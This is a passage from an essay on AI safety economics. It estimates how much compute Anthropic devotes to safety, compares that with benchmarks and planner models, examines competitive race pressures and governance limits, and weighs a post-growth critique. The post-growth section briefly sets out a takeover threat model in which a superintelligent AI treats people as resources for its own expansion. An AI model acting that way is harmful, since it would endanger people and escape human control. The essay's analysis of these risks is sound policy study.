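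Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in those six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Six percent of that gives a rough estimate of $360 million, or 2 percent of revenue. This leaves out salaries and assumes that the July week was typical. Ten companies spending at this rate would spend a total of about $7 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify.

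Other benchmarks are also well above 6 percent. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Because the promise covered only that computing power, it amounts to a smaller share as the total grows.

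This evidence does not show whether safety's share rises with wealth, which would require several years of comparable figures. If Anthropic's share had also been 6 percent a year earlier, its safety computing would have grown about fivefold but stayed the same size relative to the research it is supposed to make safe. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, a constant share is not enough to prevent catastrophe when consumption raises the danger more strongly than safety spending lowers it.

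Research budgets also understate what companies give up for safety. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Gan adds that the company has postponed releases and limited early access to some models so that safety measures could keep up. Such delays are costly for a company whose customers want more computing power than it can supply, but they do not appear in any measure of safety spending.

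The same accounts can be used to check some assumptions in Gan's takeoff model. The model gives safety 5 percent of computing power, which is close to Anthropic's figure, and doubles computing power every six months, which matches the growth in Anthropic's computing costs from mid-2025 to mid-2026. But it gives customers 45 percent, while Anthropic's paying customers received at most 27 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026. This difference could change one of Gan's conclusions. When capability research takes half of all computing power, as in the model, it is better to make room for extra safety work by serving customers less. When research takes more than about 64 percent, it is better to slow research. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's computing spending went to uses other than paying customers, but that includes free users and internal use as well as research.

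Societies face a similar choice with pandemics. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP once Covid was killing people, but they and others had spent little on preparation. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparedness would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide, roughly 0.03 percent of world output, and would require at least $10 billion a year in additional international funding. So people will pay much more to avoid a danger they can see than to prepare for one that has not arrived.

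### Whether anyone acts like the planner

Unlike the models' social planner, AI companies do not bear the risks they create for everyone else, as Jones notes.

Anthropic is an informative case because it warns publicly about existential risk. It has said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own and will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary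 to compete, although its chief executive calls for a slower pace.

Gan infers that Anthropic must value an hour of computing spent on research more than the revenue that hour would earn from customers, because the company turns away business it could serve. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which doesn't benefit the world as a whole if the rivals would build equally safe systems. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would take extra computing for safety from research instead of rationing customers further.

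Anthropic's ownership does not make it a planner either. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent wider interests. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not one designed for AI safety.

Governments have more authority but have used little of it. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six technology companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to submit their controls to independent auditors and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan observes, sets no minimum amount of computing power for safety research. Auditors could tell governments more about the risk, but the accord gives nobody the power to choose the speed of development,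 as the planner does in nearly every model.

### The post-growth objection

O'Neill and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the goal of growth itself, because developing AGI in an economy devoted to endless growth raises social, environmental and existential risks. They are post-growth economists, who want wealthy countries to pursue well-being, equality and environmental sustainability instead of higher GDP.

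They also worry that an AI built in such an economy would learn to pursue exponential growth, and that a superintelligent one might treat people as resources for its own expansion. They would rather have AI aim for "enough", meeting several human needs within environmental limits without pushing any single goal to an extreme. This is the weakest part of the argument, because they give no evidence that AI systems take on the goals of the economy that builds them, and developers do not train models to maximize GDP. Single-minded pursuit of any goal can be dangerous, and even an AI told to secure "enough" might go to extremes to make sure of it.

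Their argument about companies is stronger. They say that competition, profit and speed pull developers away from safety, which agrees with the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and with Jones's view of AI companies. They propose turning the main laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or moving the work to a public institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would also cap the energy or computing power AI uses, and favour specialized tools over systems that act on their own. Some of these measures could reduce the pressure to race. But governments also want powerful AI for military reasons, and a country that stopped pursuing growth would still have armed rivals.

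The environmental argument is that producing more can cancel out gains in efficiency. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more instead of keeping the savings, and O'Neill and colleagues expect explosive growth to overwhelm any such gains. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, this would mean that consumption raises the danger faster than society's protective efforts reduce it, which is more plausible for carbon emissions than for a pathogen or a rogue AI.

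They also believe that extra income does little for well-being once people have met their needs. Economists can express this as a gamma well above 1, in which case Jones's planner already takes very little risk for the sake of growth. So a person can accept this belief about income and become much more cautious about AI without giving up standard growth economics.

The main reply to the post-growth view, from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, is that stagnation is dangerous too, because a society that stopped advancing would still face the risks of its existing technology. This is a good argument against halting all technology, but post-growth economists want to choose technologies selectively and mainly object to growth in rich countries. A society could hold its consumption steady while still improving vaccines and safeguards. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own model, that makes society safer,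 provided safety spending is effective enough. The remaining dispute is over which society would actually pay for the safeguards. O'Neill and colleagues do not show that an economy without growth would keep funding the necessary research, and the evidence from AI companies and pandemics gives little assurance that a growing economy will fund safety early enough.
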